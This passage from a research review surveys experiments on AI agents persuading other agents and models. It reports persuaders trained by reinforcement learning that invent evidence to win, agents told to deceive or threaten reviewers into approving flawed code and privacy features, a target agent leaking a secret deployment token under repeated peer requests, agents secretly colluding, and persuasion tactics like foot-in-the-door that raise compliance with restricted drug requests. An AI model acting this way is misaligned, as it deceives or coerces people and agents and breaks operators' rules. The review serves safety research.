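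These results only partly support the finding that reasoning protects targets from persuasion. Judges that reasoned more were less persuadable in 19 of 30 comparisons in the one-sided tests, not many more than the 15 expected by chance. Not all judges favored the advocate that made more separate points, which won 57% to 59% of the time with Qwen3-8B as judge but only 43% to 45% with Gemini 3 Pro.

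### Persuaders trained to win

In the experiments so far, the persuaders were ordinary models instructed to persuade. Developers can also train a model on the results of its own attempts, and may not think of this as persuasion training, for example when they reward a sales agent for closing deals. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) studied what a persuader learns when training rewards only success.

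The experiment used an existing dataset of 1,221 games based on criminal trials held at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. The persuader played the prosecutor and could use only a fixed list of evidence. After each of three exchanges, the target, playing a juror, stated the probability that it would convict. The persuaders were two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the better-rewarded ones. The reward was the juror's final probability minus its initial one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting, regardless of whether the persuader told the truth.

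The training worked very well by its own standard. Qwen3-8B initially raised a stubborn juror's probability of conviction, which started at 10%, by 37 points on average. After 100 training steps, the increase was 86 points out of a possible 90.

The persuaders invented more evidence as they became more successful. In games with stubborn jurors, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six during training. By the end, nearly every one of these games contained false information, compared with 73% of games for a persuader trained against a neutral juror. Targets that are harder to convince may therefore push persuaders towards worse methods, which is a drawback of using more sceptical targets to solve the problem. The persuaders also fabricated claims in two settings outside their training, selling a house viewing and giving nutrition advice.

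Wei and colleagues looked for the cause in 8,800 games by comparing the tactics used with the juror's final belief, after adjusting for the case, the model and its instructions. Misrepresenting the evidence, inventing it and pressing the juror to change its belief were among the tactics most strongly associated with success. Honest tactics such as logical argument were also associated with success, but the reward gave the persuader no reason to prefer them. The researchers call the pressure on the juror "belief coercion", but their example is an urgent request to update a belief, which is milder than coercion by threats or penalties.

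Some of the persuader's fabricated claims may have been mistakes rather than lies, though the juror ends up with the same false belief either way. The researchers collected fabricated claims and asked the persuader whether they were true, sometimes in isolation and sometimes in the middle of the trial. Claims from later in training were easier to recognise as false, but later versions of the persuader were worse at recognising them. All versions made more errors when asked mid-trial, in the role of prosecutor.

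Teaching the persuader to detect fabrications did not reliably make it more honest. The best compromise combined instructions about acceptable tactics, a few honest examples to imitate, and a reward penalty for dishonest tactics. Applying the penalty requires detecting dishonesty, which is much easier with a fixed list of evidence than in an open conversation.

A single model played every juror, so the trained persuader may have learned only what works on that model. However, *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) found that the skill of persuaders trained in a different simulated environment transferred to targets they had not met in training. These persuaders were rewarded during the conversation for changes in the target's estimated belief, and they also learned to find out what the target thought before trying to change it.

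### From stated beliefs to later work

Jeong and colleagues tested whether an agent that changes its mind about one matter then works differently on another, an effect they call persuasion propagation. They gave an agent a persuasive argument on a controversial topic, such as online privacy, and asked it to commit to the new position in its own words. The agent then did an unrelated task, either writing a program or researching a subject on the web. A comparison group went through the same steps with neutral material, and a third group went straight to the task.

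Agents that had read persuasive arguments spent 56% longer on web research and visited 16% more websites than the neutral group. In programming, they took about half as long and made larger revisions. The researchers conclude that persuasion affected later behaviour even though it was unrelated to the task.

Their third group makes the conclusion less secure:

| Average result | No earlier conversation | Neutral conversation | Persuasive conversation |
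|---|---|---|---|
| Web research, seconds | 83 | 61 | 96 |
| Websites visited | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Programming, seconds | 21 | 51 | 25 |
| Average size of a revision | 8.3 | 5.0 | 7.9 |

On most of these measures, the agents exposed to persuasion behaved much like agents that had had no conversation, while the neutral group differed from both. It is therefore possible that the neutral material disrupted the agents and the persuasive material mostly didn't. Web activity was also broadly similar in agents that changed their position and agents that read the argument but kept their old one. If a new belief had caused the difference, only the agents that changed their position should have shown it.

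Jeong and colleagues checked whether the combinations of persona and persuasive tactic that most often changed the agent's position also changed its work the most. They found no reliable relationship on any measure of programming or web research. The results varied so much that they could have missed a modest relationship, but the finding doesn't support using a persuasion score to predict how an agent will act on unrelated tasks.

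In another experiment, the researchers skipped the persuasion and wrote a belief directly into the agent's context before the task. Agents told that they believed the claim made 3.2 searches on average, compared with 4.4 for agents told that they disbelieved it and 4.3 for a neutral group. So a stated belief can affect unrelated work. But the stated belief reduced searching, while the persuasive conversation had increased it relative to the neutral conversation. This suggests that the two experiments measured different effects. The main experiments also used only GPT-4.1-nano, with five claims and five tasks of each type.

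### Low stakes and ageing models

The targets in the persuasion tests had little reason to resist. In the protocol of Bozdag and colleagues, the target only has to assess the claim and discuss it. Conceding doesn't harm a user or cause problems in a later step. Even a model that acts as a judge is finished once it names the winner. A real task might make an agent more resistant by giving it something to protect, or more compliant if agreeing is the quickest way to finish. Tests of stated belief can't show which effect is stronger.

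Models' scores also go out of date quickly, and newer models aren't uniformly better or worse. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) adapted nine published tests of persuasiveness, including the one by Bozdag and colleagues, and ran them on the same 15 models. Seven models came first on at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Across the eight tests that gave reliable results, the average correlation between rankings was only 0.25, where 1 would mean the same order every time and 0 no relationship.

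Refusals were part of the reason. The researchers scored refusals as zero, and capable models often refused the manipulative tasks, so a low score could mean that a model was unwilling to persuade rather than bad at it. The study varied the persuaders and kept the target fixed. It is unclear whether rankings of susceptibility are equally unstable, but GPT-4o's change of rank between one argument and four suggests they might be.

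## Experiments on changing another agent's decisions

In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith and colleagues gave their targets jobs and, in the review settings, rules to apply and documents to check. They recorded the targets' decisions rather than their reported beliefs.

### The five settings

In three of the settings, the target is a reviewer that must approve or reject a proposal. Every proposal contains a flaw that should lead to rejection:

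- In the privacy review, an operations agent submits a new software feature to a compliance agent, which applies a long policy based on European data protection law. One feature scores employees on their use of the office chat system, for use in performance reviews, without the risk assessment that the law requires.
- In the code review, an author agent submits code for release. One program creates login tokens that are partly predictable, and another gets some invoices wrong by a cent. The reviewer can run security tests that expose the flaw.
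- In the methodology review, a writer agent submits a report on impulsiveness in dogs. The research plan called for two new statistical analyses, but the report contains only one of them and states that it followed the plan.

In the other two settings, the agents are equals:

- In scheduling, two assistants look for a meeting time for their users. Each user's preferred slot clashes with an appointment in the other's calendar, and only one slot suits both.
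- In shared research, two agents study how a weak AI model can help to train a stronger one. Each has its own approach and posts findings to a forum that both can read. The persuader's hidden goal is to get the other agent to drop its approach for one the persuader has chosen.

In the baseline arm of the reviews, the persuader presents its proposal neutrally and accepts the decision. In the three treatment arms, it is told to win approval by persuasion, by deception or by coercion. In the coercion arm, it also has tools to file complaints against the reviewer or put a fictional employee's career at risk. The scheduling setting has the same four arms, with a fair negotiation as the baseline. The research setting tests only persuasion.

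For the first four settings, Smith and colleagues paired six persuaders with three targets and collected over 52,000 usable transcripts. The persuaders were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6. The targets were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma-4-31B.

### How often reviewers approved flawed proposals

At baseline, reviewers approved about 8% of the flawed proposals. They approved 27% when the persuader was told to persuade, 40% when it was told to deceive, and 14% when it was told to coerce.

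Smith and colleagues report two estimates of these effects. The effect of assigning the prompt compares all treated runs with all baseline runs, even if the persuader refused its instructions or used the wrong method. It estimates what would happen if someone deployed an agent with those instructions. The effect when influence is attempted includes only treated runs in which the persuader used the assigned method and broke none of the experiment's other rules. A persuasion run that contains a false claim doesn't count, for example. The table shows both estimates as percentage-point increases in approval:

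| Instructions | Effect when influence is attempted | Effect of assigning the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 35.5 | 31.2 |
| Persuasion | 17.7 | 18.9 |
| Coercion | 15.0 | 5.7 |

The estimates for coercion differ so much partly because some persuaders refused to coerce. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 95% of coercion runs, 69% of deception runs and 13% of persuasion runs. Claude Opus 4.6 refused in 26% of coercion runs, while the other four models refused in at most 4% of runs in any arm.

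The first estimate is also less reliable because it depends on which runs are left after filtering. Only 20% of coercion runs qualified, and they may differ from the rest in other ways. To check the estimate, Smith and colleagues divided the effect of assigning the prompt by the share of runs in which the prompt produced an attempt. In the full data, the coercion prompt raised approvals by 5.9 points and produced threats in about 62% of runs, which gives 9.5 points per attempt. Approvals also rose somewhat in runs that had the prompt but no threat, and correcting for this lowers the figure to about 6. The table's estimate of 15 points is therefore probably too high. The same checks give about 20 points for persuasion and 36 for deception, close to the original estimates.

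The effects also varied between the three reviews. These are the effects of assigning the prompt, in percentage points:

| Setting | Persuasion | Deception | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy review | 16.2 | 36.9 | −0.7 |
| Code review | 27.4 | 31.4 | 13.9 |
| Methodology review | 10.4 | 13.6 | 8.6 |

Surprisingly, threats had no detectable effect on the privacy reviewer. One would expect them to work better there than in code review, because the privacy reviewer has more room for judgment, while the code review policy states that urgency and business pressure are irrelevant.

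In about 60% of approvals after persuasion or deception, the reviewer changed its severity rating for a problem it had already found. This happened in 1% of baseline approvals.

### Threats and false claims

When reviewers rejected a proposal after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time and said 77% of the time that it had no bearing on their assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did both in almost every such rejection, while GPT-5.4 mini named the coercion in 60% and said it had no bearing in 53%.

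A reviewer might be influenced by a threat and still write that it wasn't, but the approval rates also suggest that threats added little. Kimi K2.6 made threats in 98% of its coercion runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in almost none, yet each won approval in 18%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 made threats in nearly every run and won approval in only 13% and 12%.

Threats nearly always came with arguments, so the effect of the threats alone is hard to measure. In the messages approving a proposal after a threat, 71 sentences mentioned the threat or its consequences, but none gave it as a reason to approve. Smith and colleagues suggest that the arguments alone may have persuaded the reviewer, or that they may have let the reviewer give in to the threat without appearing to.

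Reviewers approved proposals more often when the persuader made a false claim. In the deception arm, the approval rate was 43% with a false claim and 27% without one. In the privacy review, the rates were 48% and 16%. The researchers didn't control which runs contained a false claim, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap.

In the code review, the gap almost disappeared, at 48% and 44%. This may be because a statement counted as false only if the documents in the scenario contradicted it. Smith and colleagues read 30 of the code approvals without a false claim. In 24 of them, the reviewer had relied at least partly on a statement that no document confirmed or contradicted, about how the company runs its software. An example would be a claim that a firewall blocks the dangerous traffic. The reviewer couldn't check such statements, but it often repeated them as facts.

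Although the persuasion arm's instructions forbade fabrication, 57% of its transcripts also contained false claims, compared with 3.5% at baseline. The rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5.4 to 81% for Grok 4.20. Transcripts with false claims accounted for 62% of the arm's approvals. When the researchers questioned them afterwards, the persuaders reported making false statements in only about a third of these transcripts, so many of the claims may have been mistakes.

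The 18.9-point increase therefore measures the effect of telling an agent to persuade, not the effect of honest persuasion alone. Excluding the transcripts with false claims gives a similar increase of 17.7 points, but the remaining transcripts may still contain made-up claims that nobody could check.

The 57% figure is also uncertain because an AI grader identified the false claims, and an audit of 104 transcripts found that 23% of the grader's flags were wrong. The researchers then removed five common types of error, which made up about 6% of all flags, so some mistakes probably remain.

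### Agents that work as equals

In scheduling, a persuader scores 1 for its preferred slot, 0.5 for another slot that its user can accept, and 0 for a slot that clashes with its user's calendar or for no meeting at all. The table shows the results:

| | Baseline | Persuasion | Deception | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader got its preferred slot | 2.7% | 36.3% | 69.7% | 53.5% |
| No deal | 0% | 34.9% | 13.4% | 44.7% |
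| Persuader's average score | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.54 |

Persuasion won the preferred slot far more often than the baseline did, but so many negotiations failed that the average score didn't improve. Most of the failures involved Claude Sonnet 4.6. As a target, it offered a slot that suited both users in 94% of persuasion runs, but the persuader usually held out for its own preference, and 62% of the runs ended without a deal. Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 mini agreed to the persuader's preferred slot in 47% and 62% of runs, respectively.

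Some of these concessions may have come from the persuader's refusal to give way rather than its arguments, because the treatment instructions told it to argue for its preferred slot and hold out for it, while the baseline instructions did not. Deception had an advantage because neither assistant could see the other's calendar. The coercion figures aren't fully comparable with the others because a configuration error stopped those negotiations after eight turns instead of twelve.

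In shared research, persuasion raised the rate at which targets changed direction by 21.4 percentage points, but the result depended heavily on the persuader. When the target was Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 raised the rate by 67 points, another copy of Sonnet 4.6 raised it by 62 points, and GPT-5.4 mini had no effect.

The research setting provides the study's best evidence of persuasion without lies, because fabrication was rare there. The persuader could influence the target only through its research posts. Persuasion seemed to work better with more turns. In a pilot with Sonnet 4.6 as the persuader and GPT-5.4 mini as the target, the target changed direction in 20% of 15 runs with eight turns, compared with 64% of 207 runs with sixteen.

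It is harder to say how bad these changes were. Researchers often have good reason to follow up on a colleague's findings, but here the persuader had its preferred direction before it had any results. Another small model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged whether each target had changed direction, and human annotators checked transcripts only from the study's other four settings.

### How much the design explains

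The biggest problem with the review results is that treated reviewers had more chances to approve than baseline reviewers. A baseline run ended at the reviewer's first decision, while a treated run continued after a rejection until the reviewer approved or the conversation reached eight turns. About two thirds of the approvals that followed persuasion or deception came later than the reviewer's first reply.

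At that first reply, persuasion had raised approvals by only 1.5 percentage points, deception by 5.0 and coercion by 0.7. These figures probably understate the effect of argument, because a persuader can't answer objections until the reviewer has raised them. A better baseline would let the author resubmit the proposal after each rejection without arguing for it.

Other results suggest that the extra turns explain only part of the increase. Coercion runs followed the same rule, yet approvals in the privacy review didn't rise. But deception runs without a false claim still had an approval rate 18 points above that of comparable baseline runs. Smith and colleagues think the extra turns probably account for part of that difference.

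The persuaders were also explicitly told to influence the target, so the study measures what they can do more than what they would do unprompted. *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management* describes a benchmark for unprompted behaviour, which puts a model in charge of other AIs in an ordinary office and tests whether it coerces or deceives them. Smith and colleagues asked six practitioners about the privacy review. The practitioners found the pressure on the reviewer realistic, but thought people would rarely submit a feature they knew broke the rules. None of their organisations had automated this kind of review. The coercion tools also gave the persuader more power than most companies would allow.

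The reviewers ran with reasoning turned off, while the persuaders could reason before each message. Zhao and colleagues found that reasoning made targets somewhat harder to persuade, so reviewers that reason may be less susceptible than the ones tested here.

No target was consistently the most resistant. The table shows the effect of telling GPT-5.4 to deceive each of the three reviewers, in percentage points:

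| Target | Privacy review | Code review | Methodology review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.7 | 62.5 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 82.3 | 36.5 | 29.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 61.3 | 42.5 | 37.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked like by far the safest choice in the privacy review but was the easiest to deceive in the code review, so testing only the privacy review would mislead an operator. The persuader also matters. When told to deceive, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's approvals in the code review by only 11 points. Results for single pairs of models are less precise than the averages, and the study could reliably detect effects in a pair only if they were at least about 13 to 25 points, but many of these differences are much larger.

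Smith and colleagues also didn't control for whether the models recognised that they were being tested. A persuader that suspected a test might behave more cautiously because of its safety training, or less cautiously because nobody could get hurt, so it is unclear which way this would bias the results.

### What agents say about trust

An argument's effect can depend on what the target has read about the persuader. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues tested this in *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, using pairs of identical models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 or DeepSeek-V3). In one version, the persuader first tried to gain the target's trust through three rounds of small talk. In others, the researchers gave the target a prewritten friendly conversation, or instructions describing the persuader as, for example, a long-term collaborator.

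They then measured trust in three ways. The target answered a questionnaire that psychologists developed for people in close relationships. It played games in which it could invest imaginary money with the persuader in the hope of getting some back. Finally, it answered questions after reading arguments against the answers it would normally give. Some of these questions were disputed, such as whether the moon has an atmosphere, and others asked which of two politicians had done more good.

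For each model and question, the argument was the same in every version, so better arguments can't explain the differences. Averaged across the models, small talk made targets change their answers to disputed questions 16 to 18 percentage points more often, depending on its style. For the politicians, the increase was 5 to 10 points. Combining small talk with instructions that described a relationship increased changes on the disputed questions by 18 to 25 points. Telling the target only that it was talking to another AI, without small talk, increased changes by about 1 point.

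These increases may not come from trust, because any earlier conversation might make a model's answers less stable, and the study had no neutral conversation of the same length for comparison. However, instructions that described a relationship raised the rate of changed answers by 10 to 20 points even without small talk, so conversation length can't fully explain the increases.

The trust that targets reported was a poor predictor of how easily they were persuaded. Buyl and colleagues compared 24 versions of trust-building and found that the versions that most improved scores on a trust questionnaire generally weren't those that made targets easiest to persuade. Correlations between the three parts of the questionnaire and the two persuasion tests ranged from −0.34 to 0.13. The two persuasion tests had a correlation of 0.88 with each other, so noisy persuasion scores alone don't explain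 the weak relationship with the questionnaire. With only 24 versions, even the correlation of −0.34 could be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish that targets that report more trust are harder to persuade.

Behavior in the investment games was no better a guide to how easily an agent could be persuaded. Small talk made DeepSeek-V3 much easier to persuade, but trust-building made it invest less when the sums were large. An operator therefore can't judge how persuadable an agent is from its own account of how much it trusts another agent, or from its behavior in a different kind of task. Agents' stated plans can also be misleading. *Colosseum* (2026) tested whether agents would secretly cooperate against the interests of their wider group. Some agents announced plans to collude but didn't follow them, while others colluded without announcing it.

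## Tests of commitment, repeated pressure and identity appeals on models

The persuaders in Smith and colleagues' experiments chose their own arguments, so the results don't show which tactics worked. Other researchers have tested one tactic at a time, usually one that psychologists had already studied in people. In most of these tests, a person writes the messages in advance and the model receives them as user messages, with no persuader agent involved. This may make the tactics look more effective than they would be between agents, because developers train models to help users and don't give peer agents the same standing.

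### Commitment and six other principles

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested Cialdini's seven principles of influence on GPT-4o mini. In 28,000 conversations, the researchers, who included Cialdini, asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted drug. Each scripted message that used a principle had a control version that didn't. The model complied with 72% of the messages that used a principle and 33% of the controls.

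The team then ran a larger test on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning turned on. For *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), they asked about six regulated substances that the models neither always refused nor always explained. Over 126,000 conversations, the principles raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The table shows compliance without and with each principle:

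| Principle | Insult, GPT-4o mini | Regulated substances, newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 19% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Unity | 2% → 47% | 23% → 45% |
| Social proof | 90% → 96% | 57% → 76% |
| Authority | 32% → 72% | 25% → 35% |
| Scarcity | 13% → 85% | 54% → 63% |
| Liking | 28% → 50% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity | 12% → 23% | 24% → 31% |

Every principle raised compliance on every newer model, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. The smaller average increase doesn't prove that newer models are more resistant, because the 2025 test included an easier request. The newer models' reasoning sometimes included comments that the user was flattering them.

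Commitment had the largest effect in both tests, but the order of the other principles differed a lot between them. Meincke and colleagues warn against treating the results as a ranking, since the effects depended on how they worded each message. The control messages support this warning, because compliance with them ranged from 2% to 90% for the same insult. The 90% came from the social-proof control, which stated that only 8% of other models had agreed. If the model had treated other models' behaviour as evidence, that low figure should have made it less likely to comply.

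The commitment test was a version of foot-in-the-door. The researchers first made a milder request of the same kind, which the model granted, and then made the main request. In the control, they made only the main request. The model in the commitment condition therefore had an example of a compliant answer in its context, which might have raised compliance even if the model had not written it.

### After a refusal or a harmless question

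Complying with an earlier request doesn't always have this effect. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, asked nine models 60 questions requesting negative opinions about real institutions. Compliance was about 18 percentage points lower on average when the model had first answered a harmless factual question on the same topic. The nine models included the three from the 2026 persuasion test. Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance fell from 30% to under 1%, and GPT-5 mini's from 46% to 12%. The two studies used different requests, but together they suggest that the earlier request has to be for the same kind of act as the later one.

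Jordan mainly tested the door-in-the-face technique, in which the requester makes a large request, gets a refusal and then asks for something smaller. The technique slightly raises compliance in people on average. Jordan's large request was to rank every institution of the same type, call the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed.

Compliance rose only in Claude models, and not in all of them. After refusing the large request, Claude Opus 5 answered the smaller one 66% of the time, compared with 29% when asked directly. Three other Claude models gained between 14 and 26 percentage points. Compliance fell by 16 to 23 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and didn't clearly change in the other two models. The choice of questions can't easily explain these differences. Jordan had selected questions that Opus 5 sometimes refused, but Gemini 3.1 Pro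 refused them about as often when asked directly.

Jordan suggests that models try to be consistent with their own refusals, so the effect depends on how much the refusal covered. A model that objected only to the insults and the claim of objectivity can still give an opinion, but one that refused to judge the institutions at all can't give one without contradicting itself. The technique also failed outside these opinion questions. No model's compliance rose significantly on requests that the models had refused in public safety benchmarks, and Opus 5's fell by 13 points.

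### Repeated pressure from another agent

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) reports an October 2026 experiment in which one agent tried to persuade another to reveal a secret. The target agent had to read a configuration file and write a short status report, and its operator had told it never to share one value from the file. In the main scenario, this value was a token used to deploy software. The other five scenarios used different secrets, including a reserve price and an integration code. A peer agent that needed the value but couldn't open the file asked for it in a shared channel for up to 20 rounds.

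Qwen3-32B disclosed the secret in 66 of 152 episodes (43%), and again in 43% of a later set of 89. The smaller gpt-oss-20b disclosed it in 146 of 238 (61%). Neither model disclosed it in any control episode, where the peer discussed the task but never asked for it.

The target often refused several times before leaking. In one episode, it cited its operator's rule in four consecutive rounds, then posted the token after the peer described the request as a routine handoff between agents. Most of Qwen3-32B's leaks went straight to the team channel, where other agents could read them immediately.

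It is less clear that persistence caused the leaks. Leaks tended to come in early rounds, and gpt-oss-20b usually leaked within a round of the request. The peer also changed its wording between messages, so a later message may have succeeded because it was better. Because the control peer never asked for the secret, the 43-point difference combines the effect of asking once with the effect of asking again. Smith and colleagues' pilot with longer conversations has a similar problem, since more turns also allowed more arguments.

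The two models' rates aren't comparable either. gpt-oss-20b refused requests that named the token, so Raghav had its peer ask for the whole block of the file that contained the token. Raghav acknowledges that some of these leaks may have been careless copying. Qwen3-32B ran with reasoning turned off.

Disclosing a value once is not recruitment as this report defines it, because the target doesn't join a continuing effort, although Raghav describes the target as "recruited". The experiment does show that one agent can get another to break an explicit rule by asking openly, without hidden instructions. A classifier that read the target's activations could usually identify a leak just before the model wrote it, but gave little earlier warning.

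### Staying with a failing plan

An agent may also put pressure on itself through its own earlier work. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, repeated Staw's investment experiment with OpenAI's o4-mini. The model divided $20 million between two divisions of a company, one of which had already received money. The table shows the average amount it gave to that division, in millions of dollars:

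| Who made the first investment | After bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 4.65 | 14.41 |
| A predecessor | 5.18 | 14.19 |

The model withdrew money from failing divisions, and withdrew slightly more when it had chosen those divisions itself. People in the recent replication of Staw's study instead favoured their own choices. But the model was told that its job depended on sound judgment only when it had made the first investment, which may have made it more cautious.

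Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, likewise found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B. Mentioning an earlier investment changed how often the model continued a project by at most 1.9 percentage points in any of twelve conditions, compared with about 35 points in people. However, the prompts stated that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it would be more cost-effective, so the task required little judgment.

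Agents sometimes get stuck in the middle of a task. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) had agents answer questions by searching a small collection of invented documents. Before each search, the researchers inserted ten earlier steps into the agent's context. These steps either followed a dead end or were neutral, and both versions had the same structure and length. The researchers then recorded whether the agent switched to a productive line of search.

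A dead-end history reduced switching by 63.5 points in Qwen3-Next, 17 in GLM-5 and 15 in Claude Opus 5. It reduced switching by 4 to 8 points in five other models and not at all in MiniMax M2.5. After a neutral history, eight of the nine models always switched, so the length of the context doesn't explain the result.

Agents' persistence with dead-end work resembles escalation of commitment but lacks one of its main features. Xiao and Yu described the same dead-end work to some agents as their own and to others as someone else's, and found no detectable difference in switching. An agent trying to justify its own choices should have persisted longer with its own work. The result is more consistent with agents continuing whatever line of work is in their context. Handing a stalled job to a new agent may therefore not help if the new agent also receives the full record of failed attempts.

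Persistence also appeared in a game designed to measure when people abandon one goal for a better one. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that GPT-5 stuck with its current goal too long, more so than people did, while Qwen3 32B was about as persistent as people. The human data were already public, so the models may have seen them in training.

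Barkett and colleagues found much more escalation when they changed the social setting. Two copies of o4-mini discussing the investment as equals put more money into the failing division in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one made the decision and the other only advised. This would matter for teams of agents, but the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. It reports that the average share of money going to one division was 46.2% in one group and 99.2% in the other, but 48.7% overall, which is impossible for groups of nearly equal size.

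In the last experiment, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for over 20 years, and it gave that division 69% of a new budget on average. The executive also owned stock options tied to the division, so supporting it may have been in his financial interest. The experiment had no comparison group without the personal history, so it can't show that identity caused the choice.

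### Shared identity

The unity messages in the persuasion tests had a large effect, but they appealed to a human identity. In the 2025 test, the user told the model that the two of them felt like family. In the 2026 test, the model played a chemistry student whose sister made the request. Neither test shows how a model would respond to an appeal from a fellow AI.

The best-known evidence that models favour other AIs comes from Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*. Five models wrote descriptions of products, research papers and films. The same models then chose between items described by a model and by a person, seeing each pair in both orders. Thirteen research assistants made some of the same choices. The table shows how often each group chose the item with the model's description:

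| Item | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

The prompts never identified the author, so the models may have preferred a style rather than a group. Yu (2025) raises this objection in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* and adds that the model-written descriptions may have been more polished. The comparison with people partly addresses the second point, but it included only thirteen human assistants.

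*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the same data and found no clear sign that each model likes its own text best. Such a preference might be expected if models favoured their own kind because they recognised it. Models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), after accounting for how popular each writer was and how much each chooser liked model-written text in general. The analysis could have missed a small preference, but probably not one of five points or more. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on its business.

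The models in that dataset all date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin also reviews other research on self-preference, which gives mixed results. Panickssery and colleagues linked models' preference for their own summaries to an ability to recognise them, but two later studies found no consistent self-recognition. When Yang and colleagues gave 20 models pairs of answers of equal quality, eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's. Chae and colleagues found that labelling an answer as the judge's own was enough to change the score it received.

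Group labels can also affect how a model divides resources. Bose repeated Tajfel's experiment with gpt-oss-120B, assigning it to a group on trivial grounds and asking it to allocate points. Without an assigned personality, the model refused to allocate points in 10% to 24% of trials, depending on the condition. When the prompt named the experiment and the groups were based on painters, the model favoured its own group by roughly a fifth to a quarter of the points. The uneven refusal rates make the size of this favouritism uncertain.

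These results don't show that an agent is easy to recruit. A model that picks a product because of its description gives up nothing and breaks no rule. To test an identity appeal, researchers would need to send the same request with and without a claim of shared AI identity, and give the target a reason to refuse. In the closest test so far, by Buyl and colleagues, telling targets only that they were talking to another AI made them barely easier to persuade.

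Whether a persuader is a copy of the target may matter more than whether it is an AI. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) separates the two in a repeated game where players decide how much to contribute to a common pool. Some models are told that they are playing another AI agent, and others that they are playing themselves. The study measures cooperation in a game that permits it, so it doesn't test whether a model would break an operator's rules for a partner.

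### Different tactics for different models and subjects

A tactic that works on one model may fail on another, or on the same model when the subject changes. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o and three small open-weight models try to convince one another of false claims, such as that a German writer had worked in Paris rather than Munich. Without instructions about tactics, the models mostly repeated themselves, and the best persuader succeeded only about half the time.

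The researchers then told the persuaders to use one of eleven strategies, including flattery, appeals to authority, repetition, scarcity and claims that others agree. Scarcity raised success by 15% with Llama-3.1-8B, while easily read messages worked particularly well with GPT-4o. When Ju and colleagues divided the facts into four subject areas, the most effective strategy varied by area for most models. For example, GPT-4o accepted a false claim about a person after an appeal to authority but not after a long list of arguments, while a list worked better for a claim about an organisation's official language.

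Each model tried to persuade a copy of itself in these comparisons, so the results can't show whether a strategy succeeded because the model was good at using it or because the model was susceptible to it. Some of the appeals to authority cited invented studies, which makes them deception under this report's definitions. Still, the variation means an operator can't establish that an agent is safe by testing it against one tactic. Ju and colleagues also trained three of the persuaders on 3,000 examples of which strategies had worked, and these models learned to vary their tactics without being told to.

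### Imitation, agreeableness or consistency

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for why human persuasion tactics work on models. Meincke and colleagues favour a combination of imitation and trained agreeableness. Models learn from human writing, in which people defer to experts and keep their commitments, and developers then reward them for polite, cooperative answers.

Some direct evidence supports imitation as an explanation. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, asked 77 models to complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which are trained only to continue text, favoured the in-group, while only some of the models with further training did. A model may also imitate a famous experiment described in its training data. In Bose's version of Asch's test, gpt-oss-120B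 never followed the wrong majority unless the prompt named the experiment, in which case it did so in 83% of trials.

But imitation alone doesn't explain why the models differ. All of them were presumably trained on text about sunk costs and door-in-the-face requests, yet several showed no sunk-cost effect, and the door-in-the-face technique had opposite effects on different models.

Agreeableness explains why a model might eventually grant a repeated request, but not why one wording works better than a matched control, since an agreeable model should comply more with both. It can also hide a tactic's effect. In Bose's test of reciprocity, a peer made a costly request, sometimes after doing the model a favour. A model instructed to be warm and cooperative always agreed, and one instructed to be sceptical almost never did, whether or not it had received the favour. *Disentangling interaction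 and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2026) offers a statistical method for separating a model's general tendency to agree from its default opinion on the topic and from the influence of whichever agent spoke first.

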